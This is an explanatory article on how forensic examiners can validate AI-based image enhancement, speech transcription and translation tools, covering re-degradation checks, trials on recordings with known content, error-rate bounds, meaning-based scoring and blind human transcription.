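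General accuracy scores don't measure whether meaning is preserved. A high-definition video frame has about two million pixels, so an upscaler that got 99 percent of them exactly right could still get about 20,000 wrong, enough to add a knife to the image. A transcript that is 99 percent correct can still omit a "not" that reverses the meaning of a statement.

The examiner should write down the disputed fact, and the rival answers to it, before processing anything. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), the statutory code for forensic work in England and Wales, similarly requires laboratories to set the pass mark for a method before they start the experiments. Each requirement should also be a single testable statement. A suitable requirement would be "the software must not show a knife in a hand that holds a phone" rather than "the software must be accurate".

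### Shrinking the enhanced frame back

The quickest test for an enhanced picture is re-degradation. The examiner blurs, shrinks and compresses the enhanced frame as the phone would have, then compares the result with the source frame. If the enhanced frame shows the real scene, the two should match to within the camera's noise.

Enlarging an image fourfold in each direction replaces each recorded pixel with 16 new ones. Suppose the recorded pixel over the man's hand has a value of 60, and the enhanced version shows a bright blade there, with four pixels at 200 and twelve dark ones at 40. These average 80, so the phone would have recorded about 80 if the blade had looked like that. It recorded 60, and noise rarely changes a value by more than 5, so the enhanced picture is wrong.

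The enhancement may be correct despite a mismatch if the examiner has misjudged how the phone blurred and compressed the scene. SWGDE's *Image Processing Guidelines* list this among the questions that may arise in court about restored images. The examiner can check by filming a known object, such as the bar's sign, with the same phone from the same distance. If the calculation reproduces the sign correctly but not the hand, the enhancement is probably wrong.

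Passing the test proves much less, because different pictures can shrink to the same source pixel. Two blade pixels at 200 and fourteen dark ones at 40 average 60, and so do sixteen pixels at 60, which might be the side of a gray phone. Both pictures pass, just as both striped patterns in the earlier example shrank back to 100. A developer can also build the check into the software, adjusting every output until it matches the source, so that every output passes, including any that show a knife that wasn't there.

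Re-degradation is more informative when the examiner applies it to rival pictures. The examiner could make one sharp version of the frame with a knife in the hand and another with a phone, and degrade both. If the knife version predicts a value of 60 for the recorded pixel, the phone version predicts 66, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, then a recorded value of 60 favors the knife by:

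e^(6² / (2 × 3²)) = e² ≈ 7.4 to 1

If both versions predict 60, the ratio is 1 and the pixel doesn't help distinguish the knife from the phone. The result depends on how the examiner drew the two objects, so the test needs several knives and phones at different angles and in different light. But any support for the knife comes from the recording, not from an upscaler's training data.

Sound is harder to check this way. Adding traffic noise to cleaned speech does not recreate the sound of the particular truck that passed, so the examiner cannot look for an exact match.

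### Recordings with known content

Re-degradation doesn't show how often a program makes mistakes. To measure that, an examiner has to validate it on recordings whose content is certain. For the disputed hand, the steps would be:

1. Film many different people holding a knife or a phone.
2. Match the case as closely as possible, with the same model of phone and similar distance, light, movement and compression.
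3. Process each clip once, with the software version and settings used in the case, and keep every result.
4. Show the results in random order to people who don't know what each person held, and ask whether they see a knife.
5. Ask other people the same question about the unprocessed clips.
6. Count the phones that became knives separately from the knives that viewers missed.

Step 2 matters because artificial damage can make a program look better than it is, as it did with the number-plate upscaler that later did badly on the Curitiba footage. An examiner who can't film new clips and has to degrade good ones by computer should confirm the result on a smaller set of real recordings.

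The test needs to include people holding phones as well as people holding knives, because a program that drew a knife in every hand would make no errors on a test with only knives. SWGDE's *Artificial Intelligence Trends in Video Analysis*, an overview from 2021, likewise calls for testing proprietary software on known reference data and reporting both false positives and false negatives.

Step 5 is easy to leave out, but without it nobody can tell whether the enhancement helped. The figures in this table are invented.

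| Clips shown | Saw a knife when it was a knife | Saw a knife when it was a phone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 6 |
| Enhanced | 90 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 6 |

Viewers found 90 knives with the enhancement instead of 60, but a report of a knife was still six times as likely when there was a knife as when there was a phone. The sharper picture would therefore be no better as evidence of a knife, though a jury would probably find it more convincing. It would be better evidence for the defense, because a report of no knife from the enhanced clips was 8.5 times as likely with a phone as with a knife (85 against 10), compared with 2.25 times for the unprocessed clips (90 against 40).

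Norman and Farid (2024) ran this kind of test on faces. *An Investigation into the Impact of AI-Powered Image Enhancement* examined when AI can restore a degraded picture of a face while keeping the person recognizable to face-matching software. Biometric Update's *New international standard covers forensic biometrics in lab and field environments* reports that they tested both upscaling and deblurring on two large sets of faces. Testing whether a person remains recognizable is much closer to what a court needs than scoring how natural the face looks.

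For the disputed shout, people would record both "I'll arm you" and "I'll harm you" in similar traffic, and listeners would write down what they heard before and after noise removal. The choice of listeners affects the result. SWGDE defines intelligible speech as the share of speech that a listener can readily understand, but Fraser and colleagues object that this doesn't specify which listener or under what conditions. An audio engineer who has good headphones and has read the police file would not represent a juror well.

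### How many trials are enough

Software with a fairly high error rate can make no mistakes in 60 trials by luck, so a vendor's report of such a result would not prove that its software is reliable.

If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the error rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

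(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 60 clean trials the limit is 3/60, or 5 percent, so the results are still compatible with one error in every 20 recordings. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes about 300 clean trials, and 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. A single error in 60 trials raises the limit to nearly 8 percent.

The limit applies to each kind of error separately. Thirty trials with "arm" and thirty with "harm", all without errors, give a limit of about 10 percent for each. A program that favors the more common phrase will make most of its mistakes by substituting that phrase for the less common one.

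Testers break the condition of independence more easily than any other. Sixty frames of one man's hand are closer to one trial than to sixty, because the same light and angle affect them all. Sixty sentences from one speaker have a similar problem, because speech recognition error rates vary widely even among people with the same accent. The clips should come from different people on different occasions.

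The calculation also applies only to recordings like those in the test, so a limit of 1 percent for quiet interviews does not apply to a shout across a street. Harrington and colleagues make the same point about speech recognition, where an evaluation applies only to the system and data tested.

### Scores that compare meanings

Validating a transcript requires a way to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Word error rate can't do this. Harrington and colleagues describe two alternatives, SemDist and BERTScore, which turn text into lists of numbers called vectors. A language model produces the vectors, and texts that people use in similar ways tend to get similar ones. Both measures then calculate the similarity of two vectors, a and b, from the angle between them:

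similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom adjusts for the lengths of the vectors, so two vectors pointing in the same direction score 1.

SemDist compares whole sentences by the similarity of their vectors, and it can rate a sentence with the opposite meaning as closer to the original than a paraphrase. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but a made-up example with three shows how this happens. Suppose "I was at home" has the vector (9, 4, 1), where only the last number reflects whether the sentence is negated. "I was not at home" is then (9, 4, −1), and the similarity is 96/98, or 0.98. "I was in my flat" means nearly the same as the original but uses different words, so its vector might be (7, 6, 1), with a similarity of only 0.96, even though it preserves the alibi that the negated sentence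 destroys.

BERTScore matches each word in one text to the most similar word in the other and averages the similarity scores, in both directions. If "I was at home" becomes "I was not at home", four of the five words in the new version have near-perfect matches in the original. If the best match for "not" scores 0.6, the average over those five words is 0.92. For "He was at home", three words match and "he" might score 0.8 against "I", which gives 0.95. In a statement of 100 words, an added "not" would lower the average only to about 0.996.

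A particular model may handle negation better than in this example, whose numbers are invented. Testers can check this by having the model score two groups of sentence pairs: pairs that differ only in a "not", a pronoun, a name or a number, and pairs that differ in wording but not in meaning. If no cutoff separates the two groups, the score is unsuitable for this purpose, however well it agrees with people's ratings of ordinary text.

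Asking directly about the disputed fact is usually better. A person or a language model can read each text and answer "Does the speaker say that he was at home?", and the tester counts how often the two answers differ. This test still requires a correct transcript, so it can validate software on known recordings but can't check the disputed transcript. Ryou and colleagues' question-based measure for images works in a similar way.

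### Counting the errors that matter

Harrington and colleagues judged by hand whether each substituted word had changed the meaning. Harrington had earlier sorted substitutions into "minor" and "potentially major", but most fell into the second group, so somebody still had to work out which ones mattered. The newer yes-or-no judgment is clearer, but it also doesn't show which changes matter to the case. For example, the software turned "I didn't know that" into "I don't know that", which changes the meaning but matters only if the case depends on when the speaker knew.

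A court can be more specific because it knows what is in dispute. For a threat, the relevant errors might be changes to who spoke, whom they addressed, what they said they would do, and whether they said they would or wouldn't do it. A tester would count how many such statements had one of those facts altered. The count also needs to include deletions and insertions. Harrington and colleagues judged only substitutions for their effect on meaning, but they noticed an insertion that turned "York" into "New York".

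The count should also include passages that nobody can make out. For these, the correct output is a gap or an "unintelligible" mark, and any confident wording is an error. The system that Harrington and colleagues tested would have failed on this measure because it supplied words for most such passages.

### Listeners who have not seen the transcript

The best check on the disputed recording itself is for at least two people to transcribe the source recording separately, without having seen the software's version or knowing anything about the charge. They should mark every word they are unsure of, and someone else should compare their transcripts with the software's.

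For methods that depend on interpretation, the Forensic Science Regulator suggests a check of this kind, in which a second practitioner confirms a result without knowing what the first one found. In cell-site analysis, which uses phone records to estimate where a phone was, the check is compulsory if it is the only real control on a finding that affects the conclusion. A disputed word in a poor recording fits that description, though the rule doesn't cover transcripts.

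Agreement between two such listeners is good evidence but not proof. About a third of the students who heard the Bain call without any suggestion thought the words were "I can't breathe", so two students picked at random would agree on that phrase about one time in nine. The examiner can test a listener's reliability by mixing in passages of similar quality whose words are certain. If the listener gets half of those wrong, even a confident answer on the disputed passage deserves little weight.

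Finding such passages takes some ingenuity. For *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*, Loakes had a video of the band rehearsal, which made the words clearer than the audio alone did. Researchers could do something similar with body-camera footage when the officer also wore a better microphone.

### Comparing several systems

Running the recording through several speech recognizers takes much less work. On the clear recording that Loakes also tested, one system wrote that the speaker had moved from "Norway" instead of Galway. A reader comparing the transcripts would know at once to replay that word.

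The same recording shows why agreement between systems is weaker evidence. The speaker said that she loved MAUS, a speech-analysis program whose name sounds exactly like "mouse". Four systems wrote "mouse", which matches the sounds but is the wrong word, and a majority vote would have confirmed the mistake. Recognizers learn from similar text, so they tend to favor the same common words. If traffic noise covers the start of "arm", they may all write "harm".

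An examiner can also test a single system by changing something that should make no difference, such as the file format or the point where the clip begins. If the disputed word changes, the sound probably gives it little support. If the word stays the same, the system may still be producing it from patterns in its training data rather than from the sound. The people transcribing the recording should not see any of the machine versions until they have finished.

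### Checking a translation

Back-translation is the most familiar test of a translation. Someone translates the English back into the original language and checks whether the result matches the original. Back-translation exposed an error in the Kansas traffic stop but probably made a good translation look bad in the Kentucky case.

The more dangerous failure is when the back-translation matches the original perfectly even though the translation is wrong. Suppose one of the men outside the bar says *tenía un cuchillo* about the other, and the software writes "I had a knife" instead of "he had a knife". The back-translation will still be *tenía un cuchillo*. The false confession disappears because the Spanish leaves out the pronoun that the software had to add in English. Shrinking an enhanced picture likewise hides a false blade by removing the detail that the software invented.

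Using the same model to translate into English and back can also hide errors. If the model wrongly pairs a slang word with an English one, it may repeat that pairing when translating back. A different system or a bilingual person is more likely to reveal the mistake.

A stronger check uses two independent translators. Each works from the recording and the foreign-language transcript without seeing the machine's English, and lists every reading the words allow. A third bilingual person then examines the differences. If both translators write "I or he had a knife", the court knows that the grammar allows either subject and that only the surrounding conversation can show which one the speaker meant.

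Professional schemes for grading translations, such as Multidimensional Quality Metrics, help to describe errors by separating mistranslations, omissions and additions from problems of grammar or style, and grading each one's severity. A court should look at the list of errors instead of the total score. In one common weighting, a minor error counts for one point and a major error for five, so a translation with six awkward phrases would score worse than one whose only error turned a denial into a confession.

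### Records, and errors that repeat

These tests are of little use if the tester can't recreate what the software did. The record should include the software versions, settings and rejected outputs that Resch tells defense lawyers to ask for, along with the hash of the source file and any instructions given to a language model. An examiner who uses several programs in turn should also keep the intermediate files, so that someone can find the step where a word changed. SWGDE recommends an uncompressed format for intermediate audio files.

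Online services are harder to test because the provider can replace the model without notice. In Loakes's test, Whisper's transcript of the same recording changed within two months. The laboratory can keep a copy of a program that runs on its own computers, but it may have only the saved output from an online service. The Forensic Science Regulator requires a new validation when a change could affect the results, and notes that even a software update may need assessment.

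Generative programs often start from random noise, so two runs can give different pictures. Forensic Focus' *Unscrambling Pixels* explains that computers calculate their "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed. An examiner who keeps the seed fixed will get the same picture each time, including any errors, such as a knife that wasn't in the scene.

Deliberately changing the seed reveals more. If 62 of 100 runs show a knife and 38 show a phone, the recording doesn't establish which object it was, and an examiner who presented only a knife image would be hiding that. If all 100 show a knife, the recording may contain real evidence of one, or the model may have learned from its training pictures to associate hands in dark streets with knives. Testing the model on recordings of hands known to be holding phones would help to tell which.

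Consistent errors also spread across cases. In the slides *Using AI in forensic science*, Pugh (2024), the UK's forensic regulator at the time, warns that a quality failure can be especially serious when it lies in a system rather than with an individual. A careless examiner may spoil a few dozen cases, but a flaw in a popular transcription model would affect every police force that bought the model.

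### What forensic bodies ask for

There is still little official guidance on AI enhancement. SWGDE's *Current documents*, its list of publications as of August 2026, has only one title that mentions artificial intelligence, the 2021 overview, which is mostly about software that searches video or recognizes faces and number plates.

The most relevant American guidance is SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2022), the source of the warning about machine learning that Fredericks cited in *Puloka*. For enlarging a small object such as a weapon in a hand, the guidance suggests the blocky nearest-neighbor method, because smoother methods can mislead viewers about how much detail the camera recorded. It also warns that a courtroom monitor may automatically resize the picture again, so examiners should prepare the enlargement beforehand and bring the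 original.

SWGDE's older image guidelines accept any processing if the examiner preserves the original, documents the steps well enough for a similarly trained person to extract comparable information, presents the result as a processed image, and follows the rest of the guidance. They warn against misleading artifacts and note that totally lost information cannot be replaced, but they set no error rate. *Best practices documenting image enhancement* requires only a general written procedure for "Category One" images, which show what a camera recorded, but a record in every case for "Category Two" images, which experts analyze. A sharpened clip that a lawyer plays for the jury as an aid could fall into Category One.

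NIST, the US standards agency, warns in *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026) that generative tools can add convincing details that the person's face does not have. In one example, a face-matching system found the right person from the original security image, with a low score, but not from the enhanced version. NIST advises "extreme caution" and says that any decision about a possible match must rest on a comparison with the original image. It allows examiners to search with the enhanced image, which is sensible if a search only produces leads. However, false details in that image still influence which people the examiner compares.

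The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published its manual on enhancing images and video in 2018, several years before diffusion models became common.

England and Wales have the strictest general rules. The Forensic Science Regulator requires laboratories to assess a method's risks, test it first on simulated casework, and have the results judged by someone who took no part in developing or validating the method. The laboratory then writes a plain-language statement of the method's strengths, weaknesses and limits that a lawyer could use, ideally in no more than two pages. The Regulator's code covers video processing and the conversion and processing of audio, with lighter requirements for some simpler work. It doesn't yet cover speech and audio analysis, the category that would most naturally include opinions about disputed words.

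Under the Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulatory Notice 01/2019* (2019), an opinion based on an enhanced picture must also qualify as expert evidence. This safeguard helps when an expert testifies about the picture, but not when a lawyer shows it and lets the jurors draw their own conclusions.

### One disputed pause from start to finish

In the body-camera recording of *no lo maté*, the software's transcript has a comma after *no*, so its English version is "No, I killed him". The defense says the man did not pause and was saying "I didn't kill him", so the disputed fact is whether he paused. The parties agree in advance that the software must not reverse the meaning, whether from denial to admission or the reverse, in more than 5 percent of comparable recordings.

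The examiner first compares the cleaned audio with the source. The silence after *no* appears only in the cleaned version; in the source, the noise of a passing truck covers that moment. This shows that the software created the silence, but not whether the man paused under the noise. Running the same software again produces the same comma, but this is no further evidence that he paused.

Two Spanish speakers who know nothing about the case then transcribe the source recording. One writes the denial. The other writes *no*, marks the next syllable as inaudible, and continues with *maté*. Neither hears a clear pause, but neither can rule one out.

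For the validation, 60 people from the man's region record both sentences on the same model of body camera while trucks pass, which gives 120 clips. If the software turns 9 of the 60 denials into confessions and 1 of the 60 confessions into a denial, it fails the agreed standard, because 9 out of 60 is 15 percent.

The prosecution could reply that the transcript is still useful because the software wrote a confession for 59 of the confessions and only 9 of the denials, a ratio of more than 6 to 1. But all ten errors occurred in clips where the truck covered the start of *lo*, as it did in the real recording. There were 20 such clips of each sentence, and the software wrote a confession for 19 of the confessions and 9 of the denials, a ratio of only about 2 to 1. The average over all the clips therefore overstated the strength of the evidence about threefold.

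Two translators confirm that the English is correct if the comma is correct. Back-translation would not have revealed the problem, because "No, I killed him" translates back into Spanish as *No, lo maté*. The examiner can now report that the recording doesn't establish whether the man paused, and that the software's comma is weak evidence that he did. The transcript should mark the passage as uncertain, and any summary based on the comma needs correcting.

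### What it costs, and what people have tried

Recording 60 speakers for this example might take two or three working days, and finding them would take longer. The blind transcription takes little work because it covers one sentence, but transcribing whole conversations accurately enough to serve as a reference takes far more. Harrington and colleagues needed several rounds of correction for only 65 minutes of clear speech.

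That expense is reasonable in a murder trial but cannot be met in every shoplifting case or probation meeting. Comparing systems, changing the seed and shrinking an enhanced frame back to its original size take minutes or hours, so they can serve as a first screen. A failure would justify the slower tests, which would still be needed after a pass if the case depends on the detail.

Researchers have already validated software on known number plates, faces and speech, compared recognizers on the same forensic-style recording, and counted the errors that change meaning. Examiners keep logs, and English cell-site analysts do blind checks. Other parts are still proposals. French and Fraser suggest giving transcribers background facts in stages, and Fraser and colleagues planned to begin work on their combined procedure for enhancement and transcription with an international survey of what enhancement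 can achieve. No court in the cases described here had a validation study that matched its recording, and the court in *Puloka* based its decision partly on the lack of one.

Laboratories could share much of the cost of testing. The Forensic Science Regulator allows a laboratory to rely on another's validation if it checks that the data meet its own needs. The laboratory must provide extra evidence if it will use the method differently. One public laboratory could test a common body camera in street noise, with speakers of several accents, and publish the clips and results. A defense lawyer with a disputed sentence in a recording would then need only the few extra recordings that match it.
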